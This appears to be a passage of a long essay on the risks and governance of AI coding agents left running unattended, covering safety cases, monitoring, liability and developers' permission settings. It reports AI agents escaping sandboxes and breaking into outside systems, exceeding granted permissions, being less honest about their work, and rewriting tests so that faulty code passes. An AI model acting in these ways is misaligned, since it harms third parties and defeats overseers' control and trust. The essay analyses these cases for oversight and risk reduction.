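Expected loss also doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all together. Suppose 1,000 companies run the same agent every night, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 that night. The expected total loss is $50,000 a night, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, an average of one company a night suffers a loss, and six or more do so on only about one night in 1,700. If they have a common cause, such as a software package that causes every copy of the model to make the same mistake, all 1,000 companies lose $50,000 on one night in 1,000, on average, and none loses anything on the other nights.

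An insurer could cover the independent losses from premiums, but it would need $50 million in reserve for the common failure. Each company's loss would probably also be larger, because they would all need the same repair specialists at the same time. A company that calculates its own expected loss has no reason to notice either problem.

Copies of a model share the same weights, so they probably share more blind spots than a thousand human employees would. We don't know how often they fail together in practice, though it presumably depends on how similar their tasks and settings are. Safeguards stacked within one company could also share blind spots. Two gates that each miss 11% of harmful commands would together miss about 1% if their errors were independent, but up to 11% if they missed the same commands. A second gate built on the same model may therefore add much less protection than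 its own catch rate suggests.

### Reducing the damage instead of the error rate

A more reliable model would reduce the expected loss, but by less than its success rate suggests. Most of a coding agent's failures are harmless (a bug stays unfixed, for example), so a model can complete many more tasks without becoming much less likely to do something disastrous. Even halving the chance of a harmful command would only reduce the nightly agent's expected loss behind the gate from $5.51 to $2.75.

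Reversibility can reduce the expected loss even more. If the company keeps backups and has practised restoring them, the worst outcome of a bad deletion might be $2,000 of staff time instead of $50,000, and the expected loss falls to $0.22. Backups limit the size of the loss, *L*, so they help no matter how wrong the estimate of its probability, *P*, is. They also limit the damage if every copy of the model fails on the same night.

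Narrow permissions can remove a kind of harm altogether. An agent that tests its fixes on invented customer records cannot leak real ones, so the company does not have to estimate how often the agent would try. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists this kind of reasoning first among four categories of argument for an AI system's safety, as a total inability to cause a catastrophe. In an incident inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and it tried to grant a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The gate caught the mismatch, but it would not have needed to if Claude's own credentials had been unable to grant that role.

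Amazon similarly recommends that users of its coding agent, Kiro, start with narrow access and widen it as they gain confidence in the limits on the agent, until only irreversible actions need approval. Amazon has an interest in people running its agent for longer, but the order it recommends is sensible given the figures above.

A working stop mechanism reduces harms that grow with time. Suppose the nightly agent starts leaking records at 1 a.m. and the engineer finds out at 9. If the damage builds up evenly to $50,000 over those eight hours, stopping the leak after one hour would cut it to $6,250. OpenAI now works to roughly that one-hour timetable. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely breaches of critical security boundaries,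 it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Most of that hour is spent noticing the problem and deciding what to do. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI can halt further model output in its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop order, so a faster shutdown would save very little time. During a training run in September, a model got past a block on internet access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes of the breach and that a human review began three minutes after the alert.

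OpenAI also replayed the records of its worst incident, in which its agents escaped a sandbox in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the replay, the new monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it ran the test, and a replay cannot show whether a tired person would have acted on the alert. The barge case is similar because a bargee could not have prevented the breakaway but would have had time to call the tugs.

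OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. If the nightly run uses $20 of computing, the monitor costs $4. If the monitor detected every leak, it would reduce the expected loss in the leak example from $5.51 to $0.69, a saving that would just about cover its cost. It would not reduce the loss from a single deletion or a sent email, because these are complete before any alarm.

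Limits can also fail. The model in September got out through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates web addresses, after OpenAI had tightened its controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face break-in that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A more capable model may find gaps that a weaker one missed, so a company cannot assume a limit will keep working just because it contained last year's agent. Backups are less exposed to this problem if the agent cannot reach them.

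### How many clean runs are enough?

A company might prefer to settle the matter by experience, running the agent for a while and seeing whether anything goes wrong. Suppose that it has *n* independent runs without a failure, and each run has the same unknown chance *p* of failing. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this equal to 0.05 and solve. For small *p*, the answer is close to

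*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* trials would be less than one in twenty.

Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded no failures. If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/720, or about 0.42%. If a scenario that fails once would fail every time, each set of ten attempts counts as one, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4.2%. The truth is probably somewhere in between. A common correction divides 720 by 1 + 9*r*, where *r* measures how alike the repeated attempts are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. If *r* is 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. Because *r* can't be estimated when no attempt fails, 4.2% is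 the cautious choice.

The company would need to run the nightly agent for 3,000 nights without harm, more than eight years, to show that the chance of harm per night was below 1 in 1,000. A developer with 3,000 customers could collect that many runs in one night, but they would all use the same model on the same night, so they would be weak evidence against a failure that affects every run at once. A night also counts as harmless only if someone checked for harm. If the morning checks catch only half of all leaks, the company needs twice as many nights to show the same bound.

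When a disaster would cost $100 million, past experience can't show that the risk is low enough. Keeping the expected loss below $10 a night requires a chance of disaster under 1 in 10 million per night, and showing that from experience would take 30 million nights without a disaster.

Makers of driverless cars faced this problem first. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. As *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate with human drivers. The rule of three gives the same number, since 3 divided by 275 million is 1.09 per 100 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take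 about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

### Licensing in stages

Kalra and Paddock warned that it might be impossible to establish a self-driving car's reliability before the public used it. Regulators allowed the cars onto roads in stages, without waiting for statistical proof. California's Department of Motor Vehicles grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. In 2021 it gave Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, a deployment permit limited to parts of San Francisco, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 miles an hour. In October 2023, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, the department suspended the company's driverless permits but let it continue testing with a safety driver.

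The restrictions kept the possible harm small while the company gathered evidence about whether the cars were safe, and they left the regulator with an intermediate step to fall back on. A deployer can restrict an agent in the same way. The nightly agent could start with invented customer records and no internet access, then gain access to a few approved servers after a period of clean logs, and lose that access if it misused it.

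A commentary on Mondaq, a site for professional advice, proposes that whole companies adopt agents in stages. They would start with personal productivity, move on to back-office work, then consider narrow sales and service agents, and approach complex, high-consequence work last, if at all. The advice is based on its writer's experience, not on data. Success at an early stage may also be poor evidence about a later one. A bank would learn very little about how an agent would handle payments from a year of its well-drafted internal memos. With driverless cars, early success is better evidence, because driving on a quiet street at night takes some of the same skills as driving on a busy one at noon.

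*Managing frontier AI risk* describes a similar progression for OpenAI's models, from sandboxed research to use by OpenAI's employees to release, with a safety review before each advance. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model behaves, it relies most on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. Unlike Cruise, OpenAI decides for itself whether to move to the next stage.

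### New versions and new tools

The rule of three assumes that every run comes from the same process. When the developer replaces the model, the old runs came from a different process, and it is unclear how many of them should still count. A new version can be less safe than the old one. In September, OpenAI had to abandon the release of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model had done worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, which measure how far a model does what people want. It was less honest about what it had done, and it would push ahead with a task without asking permission. A deployer who had built up a clean record with GPT-6 Astra and switched over without new checks would have relied on evidence about a better-behaved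 model.

OpenAI had planned that release for about a month after the previous one. If a company's agent changes model every month, its record with any one version never exceeds about 30 nights, which gives an upper bound of about 10%. The company could keep an older version longer, but would then miss improvements, including safety fixes.

An agent's record is also weaker evidence once the agent gets new tools or longer tasks. If it had no way to send email, a thousand nights without a misdirected email don't show that it will use an email tool safely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees trying out a model for long-running work encountered kinds of failure that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.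 The episode supports releasing agents gradually and suggests that a good score on short tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave in a run that lasts all night.

### What a safety case adds

If neither an average nor a track record is enough, a deployer needs to combine several kinds of partial evidence. Dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that argues step by step, from evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which it will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the claim to deployment in a given context. Context matters because the same model can be safe enough with a database of invented records and far too dangerous with the live one.

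A safety case for the nightly agent might contain claims like these:

| Claim | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot leak customer records | Its copy holds only invented records, and an engineer has searched it for real ones | Someone adds real data |
| It cannot change the product unseen | The repository refused a test change that nobody had approved | New credentials or a new tool |
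| It can contact only approved servers | A red team (people or models hired to attack the system) tried to get out and failed | A more capable model, or new network settings |
| Someone can stop a run within an hour | A surprise drill at 3 a.m. | New staff or a new alert system |

None of these claims depends on the invented 1-in-1,000 chance. The last column also helps the company decide what to do when the developer releases a new model. It would have to repeat the red-team exercise, but it could keep its evidence about the invented records. If the company had only a track record, it would have to start again or guess.

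A safety case can still be wrong, and the people who write it usually want the deployment approved. OpenAI's engineers presumably believed something like the claim about approved servers about their own network before September. A good case would therefore also cover what happens if a claim is false. If the nightly agent escaped onto the internet, it could not leak customers' data because its records are invented, though it might still do damage elsewhere.

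OpenAI has moved towards the method since the summer's incidents. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star" because AI systems become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The guidelines include records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, attacks on the sandbox by models from the training run, and a monitor that can pause a run automatically, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They cover training but not deployment, whether inside or outside the company.

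In November OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases. Its account of safeguards also covered deployment, including Codex on customers' own computers. OpenAI said its internal safety group "may" review the decisions, under the oversight of a board committee. This is a weaker check than a regulator's permit because outsiders cannot tell which decisions the group reviewed or what evidence it saw.

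A developer's safety case also cannot cover conditions that only the deployer controls. OpenAI or Anthropic can test how often a model tries to get around a network block, but only the company running the nightly agent can check whether its backups restore and whether anyone answers the phone at night.

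## Risk to people who never agreed, and who answers for it

A safety case for the nightly agent mainly protects the company that writes it. But suppose the agent is looking for documentation on a software package and finds a site that a volunteer runs from a small rented server. It sends so many thousands of page requests that the server fails and loses data. The volunteer is not a customer and gains nothing from the company's bug fixes.

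Suppose an agent's night of work is worth $400 to a company but carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing an outsider $50,000. Subtracting the expected loss of $50 leaves $350 in favour of running the agent. The result would be the same if the company itself stood to lose the $50,000.

### Three objections to relying on the total

One objection concerns consent:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk wrongs them unless they have agreed to it or something else can take the place of their agreement.
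2. The volunteer has not agreed.
3. A benefit to other people cannot take the place of his agreement.
4. So running the agent wrongs him, even if the total benefit is positive.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Nobody could have asked the volunteer for consent, because the agent chooses overnight which sites to visit. The other two premises are harder to defend in full. Read strictly, they would let anyone veto any serious risk that others create, which would rule out most driving and most agents.

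Even without a veto, consent limits how much risk an agent may take. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a design in which the agent acts as its user's proxy and copies the user's attitude to risk. A company that likes long odds can reasonably want such an agent to handle the company's money, but the company can't accept long odds on the volunteer's behalf.

The legal scholar George Fletcher offers a different objection in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argues that people have to bear, without compensation, only the risks that they all impose on each other to roughly the same degree. A pilot endangers the people under the flight path, who pose no similar danger to him, so he owes them compensation if he crashes and harms them. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other equally, so neither owes the other anything unless one of them flies carelessly. The company's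 agent endangers the volunteer's server, which poses no similar danger to the company. If Fletcher's premise is right, the company owes the volunteer compensation for the damage.

This conclusion is weaker than a ban. Fletcher explains who should pay after an accident, and many of his examples, such as blasting and crop dusting, are reasonable activities that courts let continue. He also excuses people who could not have known of the danger. After the incidents of 2026, a company with an unattended agent would struggle to use that excuse.

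Under Fletcher's test, wide adoption of agents weakens the objection between companies that use them but leaves it as strong as before for everyone else. Two companies whose agents visit each other's servers every night expose each other to similar risks, like the two pilots. The volunteer, who runs no agent, is like the person on the ground, exposed to the risk without imposing any in return, no matter how many companies use agents.

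Adam Slavny, in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason why one-way risk should matter in itself. He thinks two other considerations override it: how easily each side could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. In the volunteer's case, these lead to the same result as Fletcher's test, since the company could have capped the agent's requests and takes all the benefit. The results would differ if an agent damaged a database that its owner had left open to the internet without a password, because the risk would still run one way but the owner could easily have avoided it.

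The most direct objection to adding up risks and benefits concerns their distribution. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) includes among its myths the idea that decisions about risk should weigh total risks against total benefits. The argument is that one person's gain does not make up for another's loss unless the loser is compensated, and a total leaves out who gains and who loses. A positive total therefore cannot justify the risk to the person who loses.

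The technical vocabulary makes it easy to overlook who bears a risk. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) lists the statistical expectation value of unwanted events as one common meaning of "risk", and the calculations for the nightly agent used the word this way. The $50 is a risk in that sense whoever has to bear it. In *Distributive and Corrective Justice* (2000), Keating argues that fairness in accident law depends on how the burdens and benefits of a risky activity are shared.

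A defender of the sum can answer that the company gains enough to compensate everyone it harms. It could pay $50 a night into a fund for outsiders and still be $350 ahead. This is a good answer only if the company actually pays, because otherwise the volunteer is left with a broken server and no compensation.

### The comparison with ordinary risks

People expose strangers to small risks all the time, by driving to work or keeping a dog, so a right never to face a risk from anyone else would make ordinary life impossible. Hansson accepts this and holds that everyone has a presumptive moral right not to be exposed to risk, which an equitable system of risk-taking can override if it works to the exposed person's advantage.

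Driving roughly fits that description. Most people endangered by traffic also travel by road or depend on goods moved by road. Drivers carry insurance, and voters have some say in the speed limits. A risk can be small without any of these conditions holding, so someone who defends the nightly agent by comparing it with driving has to show that similar arrangements exist for agents.

Mutual benefit is easier to claim than the other conditions and harder to check. The volunteer may gain from cheaper and better software, but a company could cite a benefit that vague to justify nearly any commercial risk. Agents that stayed off his server might also have produced the same software.

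Compensation is possible only if the volunteer can find out whose agent did the damage and the company has money or insurance. It works for a broken server but works badly for a leaked home address, because no payment makes the address secret again.

People affected by an agent can have a fair say without each being asked in advance. Site owners could post rules for automated visitors that agents would have to obey, and outsiders could help write the public rules for agents. Including a contact address in each of the agent's requests would also let anyone affected complain while the agent was still running.

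The total risk to each person, from everyone who imposes it, also has to be small. Suppose each company's agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance per night of breaking the volunteer's server. One company's agent would break it about once in 270 years, and the company could honestly call that risk negligible. But if 1,000 companies run such agents independently, the chance that at least one breaks the server within a year is about 97%.

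### The responsibility gap

Compensation and complaint both require someone to answer for the agent. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argues that for some machines there may be no such person. He holds that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and that control requires being able to foresee what it will do. Neither the makers nor the operators of machines that learn can foresee this, so he concludes that there is a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

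Matthias contrasts machines that learn with a candle. Someone who burns down a house by using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. The instructions, written or understood, mark the boundary by setting out how the product will behave. An elevator that learns from a building's traffic has no such boundary. If it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour and she misses an important meeting, the manufacturer can say that the elevator had changed its own settings since the sale. Software agents make it even harder to assign responsibility because they act outside what Matthias calls their creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later.

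Matthias wrote about machines that keep learning while they work. The nightly agent's model usually stays the same all night, but the agent's actions depend on the pages and error messages it comes across, so nobody can predict individual actions well.

People can be responsible for a risk even when they couldn't have predicted the particular harm. A company can know that an agent with open internet access will sometimes damage something, even if it can't know what or when, just as a dog's owner can know that the dog might bite without knowing whom. Matthias dismisses such statistical knowledge because it doesn't guarantee against errors. But a company that knows the odds and runs the agent anyway has made a choice it can answer for. Matthias comes close to conceding this in a note, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators in his example without advertising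 the dangers.

He also assumes that society can't do without these machines, citing planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis. Society can do without an agent that fixes bugs overnight with unlimited internet access. The company could limit the access and lose only some convenience.

"Responsible" can also mean deserving blame, owing an explanation, owing repair, or having a duty to prevent the next accident. The gap is most plausible for blame. An engineer who took sensible precautions may deserve no blame, while her company still owes the volunteer an explanation and a new server. Matthias has come to stress power more than prediction. He told The Irish Times in 2023 that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

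### Can people control an agent while they are asleep?

Military ethicists faced this problem with weapons that choose their own targets. Some argued that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on is present but has no real control. Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved dangerous commands, were in a similar position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a person can have control from a distance if the system meets two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

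A system tracks human reasons if it responds to the moral reasons and facts that matter in its situation, and would have acted differently had they been different. Good results alone do not show this. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs very well, but it relied on snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

One test of the nightly agent is whether it would have left the volunteer's site alone if he had posted a notice forbidding automated visits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a driverless car to follow society's traffic rules rather than one driver's peculiar reading of them. The nightly agent would likewise have to respond to outsiders' interests as well as the company's wishes, at least where laws and posted notices express those interests. The spring test of Claude Code's gate is discouraging, because the agent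 often exceeded what its own user had authorised and the gate usually did not stop it, and a stranger's reasons are probably harder to infer than a user's.

The company can meet the condition by restricting what the agent can reach, as well as by improving its judgement. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has its own lane. Similarly, the company can give the agent invented records and access to only a few approved servers. The agent then doesn't need to recognise the volunteer's interests, because it can't reach his site.

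Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her accountable for it. She can meet this condition before the run starts. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink earlier. Similarly, an engineer who gives the agent open internet access at six in the evening is responsible for what it does at three the next morning, if she understood the danger.

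Often no single person has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. The nightly agent could easily have the same problem. The developer's staff know how often the model oversteps but have never seen the company's network, while the company's engineer knows the network but trusts the model too much after sixty nights without incident. The agent then fails the tracing condition, even if everyone involved is conscientious.

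An agent confined to invented records and approved servers can therefore be under meaningful human control even while everyone is asleep, provided that someone who understands both the model and the network has accepted the job. If the agent has access to real records and the open internet, it probably fails on tracking, and waking an engineer to approve its commands would do little to fix that.

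Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open how responsive a system must be, so two people could apply their tracking condition to the same agent and disagree about whether it is met. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential, although tracing and tracking both came up often. A company could also be in control of its agent and still act wrongly, for example by knowingly letting it overload strangers' servers.

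### One named person

In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), Adam Schiavi, an intensive-care doctor and bioethicist, proposes an administrative rule for tracing agents to the people behind them. He worries about "responsibility laundering", in which people blame the agent for what they set it to do. He begins with an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. The person behind the agent contacted the volunteer only anonymously.

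Schiavi wants each agent to have an "authority envelope", a written scope that states whom the agent may contact, with what data and for what purposes, and when it must stop or ask. A publicly named "human-of-record" authorises the envelope and stays answerable for the agent. That person can pause the agent at any time without being penalised, and each of the agent's actions can be traced back to the person who authorised it.

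This would help the volunteer with the broken server, because he would know whom to call. The written scope may help even more. An engineer who has to list the servers the agent may contact, and sign the list, has to think about whether "any" is an acceptable entry.

Naming a responsible person could also become a formality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that a person who signs off on a system needs evidence, time and the power to intervene. Without them, she becomes what researchers call a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she couldn't control. This is the position of an engineer named as responsible for three hundred agents, or one who is authorized to stop an agent at night but has no alarm to wake her.

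Schiavi would keep the named person answerable even if the agent becomes able to act outside its envelope. Blaming her in that case would be the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid. It is fairer to require her to explain what happened and get the damage repaired. The company should pay, since few engineers could afford $50,000 and a rule that relied on their savings would leave the volunteer uncompensated. Schiavi argues from medical ethics and has no data on whether naming people makes them more careful.

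### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think fully autonomous agents should not exist, no matter who takes responsibility for them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much control the model has over what the program does.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
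| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything |
| Router | Which of two or more set paths to take | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to carry out a function, including the tool and its inputs | Which functions the program carries out |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

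They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over control, that a fully autonomous agent may be able to override human limits, and that full autonomy brings no clear benefit. They conclude that nobody should build such agents, and that agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

To support the claim about risk, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news, and sorted these statements under fourteen values, such as privacy and accuracy. They then judged how the risks to each value change with the agent's level of autonomy. Their findings are reasoned judgements, not measured rates of harm, and are most convincing on security. At the lower levels, developers choose what code the agent can use, so they can block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may find a way to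 reach third parties that no developer foresaw, which would endanger people like the volunteer.

In 1980, American computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. Human judgement worked in that case, but those people had a second source of information and a strong reason to use it, which someone approving an agent's two-hundredth command usually lacks.

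A larger problem is that Mitchell and colleagues define fully autonomous agents in two ways. In their text, these agents can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". In their table, writing and running new code is enough. The nightly agent therefore meets the table's definition, but if it stays in a sandbox, it doesn't meet the one in the text.

Each definition supports only part of the argument. The premise that full autonomy has no clear benefit is hard to believe under the broad definition, because companies buy coding agents to write and run code. It is plausible under the narrow definition, but the conclusion then excludes most agents in commercial use, which work under at least some permission rules or technical limits.

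Neither definition depends on human supervision. A multi-step agent with a few harmless tools can run unattended overnight, while a person can approve every command from a coding agent at the top level. The proposed ban therefore doesn't settle whether agents may run unattended. A plain-language version, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), says the benefits of semi-autonomous agents may outweigh their risks, depending on the tasks they can do and the kind of control people have.

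The claim that risk rises with autonomy also needs qualifying, because risk seems to depend more on what an agent can access than on whether someone approves its steps. Handing over control adds little risk if the person was preventing little harm, as seems to be true of most people answering permission prompts. Giving the agent a new password or an email account may add far more.

Still, the narrow definition assumes that the constraints hold. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 had been in a sandbox, and they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote the paper. An agent can become unconstrained in the middle of a run without anyone deciding that it should.

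### Checks can be automated, but who sets the goal?

Li and colleagues, writing in October 2026, try to separate the parts of oversight that software can take over from those that it can't. They first argue that if two runs of an agent leave identical logs, but only one stayed true to its goal, no monitor that reads only the log can judge both correctly. The nightly agent's log might show a page request and a normal reply whether the volunteer's server was healthy or about to fail. Adding a second monitor or an engineer who reads only the same log wouldn't help. The missing fact has to come from outside the log, for instance from the volunteer.

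They also calculate how far apart checks can be. Let *p* be the chance that one cycle of work comes out right if the earlier cycles did, and let *τ* be the chance a company wants that every cycle between two checks comes out right. The longest acceptable stretch is

*L* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down

If each cycle is 99% reliable and the company wants 95% reliability over the whole stretch, it can let the agent run for 5 cycles between checks. At 99.9% per cycle, it can let the agent run for 51. More reliable models justify longer unattended stretches, but a company has to measure the per-cycle reliability on its own tasks.

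In the paper's example of 100 cycles, a single check at the end leaves at most about a 1% chance of an error, because the model assumes that the check repairs a hundred cycles' worth of mistakes as reliably as thirteen. The formula therefore doesn't show that frequent checks always improve the final result. The case for earlier checks depends on harm that a later check can't undo, so it is better to check just before the agent contacts an outsider than at every thirteenth cycle.

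Li and colleagues think that people need to do almost no checking during a run if software can fully verify the results, as it can with a mathematical proof. People instead make sure beforehand that the specification describes the right goal. This directly supports letting agents run unattended within limits. Part of the nightly agent's job qualifies, since software can confirm that the code compiles. Whether a change does what customers need is harder to verify, so people should check at least a sample of the changes.

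One argument is that setting or revising a goal requires authority as well as information. If an agent can't fix a bug and instead rewrites the test so that the faulty code passes, it has replaced the goal of working software with the goal of passing tests, and nobody authorised the change. An unattended agent that can't fix the bug should stop and leave the question until someone is available, even if it could make a sensible guess.

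This conclusion comes from Li and colleagues' assumptions that the system serves human purposes and that a person or institution has the authority to set its goal. Anyone who accepts them should accept that people keep that authority, however good the software becomes. The paper's results from mathematical logic don't establish the conclusion, because a database could supply the facts missing from a log without any human judgement.

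For the nightly agent, though, the company holds the authority. Li and colleagues say society has to judge whether the standard it sets is legitimate, but their framework doesn't cover how. An agent could follow an authorised goal, pass every check and still break the volunteer's server, because nobody with authority over the goal had to take him into account.

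## How developers' habits turn into norms

Few companies think through consent and residual risk before they leave an agent running overnight. Most developers keep their previous settings or copy a colleague's, and their choices add up to a common practice, meaning what most people in a trade do. Whether that practice is also a norm depends on why developers follow it.

### Habits, conventions and norms

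According to the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006), a rule of behaviour is a social norm in a group if enough members know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough other people think they should follow it and perhaps will punish them if they don't (a normative expectation). Someone who would behave the same way without these beliefs is not following a social norm.

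Suppose an engineer lets her coding agent run without permission prompts. Four different patterns could explain her choice.

| Pattern | Why she does it | What would change her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | The prompts annoyed her, so she switched them off | An accident, or a new setting |
| Convention | Her team shares one settings file, and working differently would be awkward | The team switching to another file |
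| Social norm | She thinks her colleagues do it and would think less of her for holding up the work | Learning that they have stopped, or that they disapprove |
| Professional norm | Her training taught her that competent engineers work this way, and her trade can penalise those who don't | A change in what the trade teaches or punishes |

A norm could equally require supervision. Such a norm could exist even if most people broke it, because a norm in Bicchieri's sense needs only people who would conform if they had the right expectations. Engineers who are willing to read every command but see nobody else doing it may stop without deciding that the rule was wrong.

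People can also be wrong about what their colleagues think. If every engineer on a team privately dislikes unattended runs but thinks the others approve, they may all go along with them, and their settings will look the same as an enthusiastic team's. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

### What developers do

The largest body of usage data comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers interactive sessions in Claude Code and a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's API, the service through which other businesses build on its models. Claude Code at the time required approval for each action by default. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

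Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as users steadily gaining trust. But the figures compare newer users with more experienced ones, so they can't show how much any individual changed. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have disliked approval prompts from the start, while more cautious people may have used it less or given up.

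More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch from when Claude starts working to when it next stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users stop approving actions one by one but keep watching and step in when needed. If so, people are still watching many auto-approved sessions.

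On safety, the reasons people interrupt Claude only modestly support that reading. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. The most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and to stop Claude when it was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Preventing a dangerous action is not among the common reasons Anthropic lists. Someone who steps in to correct the code may also notice a command that leaks data, but these figures don't measure whether that happens. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

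The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and most turns are too short for a user to step away. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in early autumn to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

Claude labelled each action sampled from the API, and judged that 73% had a human involved in some way and 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% is an upper bound, because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when there was none. Some human involvement was found in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones.

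The 0.8% figure is the share of single actions that are irreversible, so the chance that a run of many actions includes one can be much higher. If irreversible actions were spread evenly and independently, a run of 100 actions would include at least one about 55% of the time. They probably cluster in particular jobs, so the chance could be far lower for an agent that edits code and far higher for one that writes to customers.

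Settings data from June 2026, which Anthropic published in August, are more direct evidence of people removing human checks. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, though a minority of heavy users could account for many of those sessions. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point either bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs. Anthropic gives only the combined figure, even though bypassing turns off nearly every check and "don't ask again" may exempt a single kind of command.

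Many users had also written rules that made the prompts nearly meaningless. Of active command-line users, 49.5% had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose tool such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. If those are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote such a rule made it far too broad.

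These figures come from one vendor, which published the August set to argue for a new default. The Claude Code data are overwhelmingly about software, as are nearly half the API calls. Changes to code are unusually easy to test and undo, so people may be slower to trust agents in law or medicine. The session figures also leave out scripted runs, which would usually include an agent like the nightly one, so they may miss much of the least supervised work.

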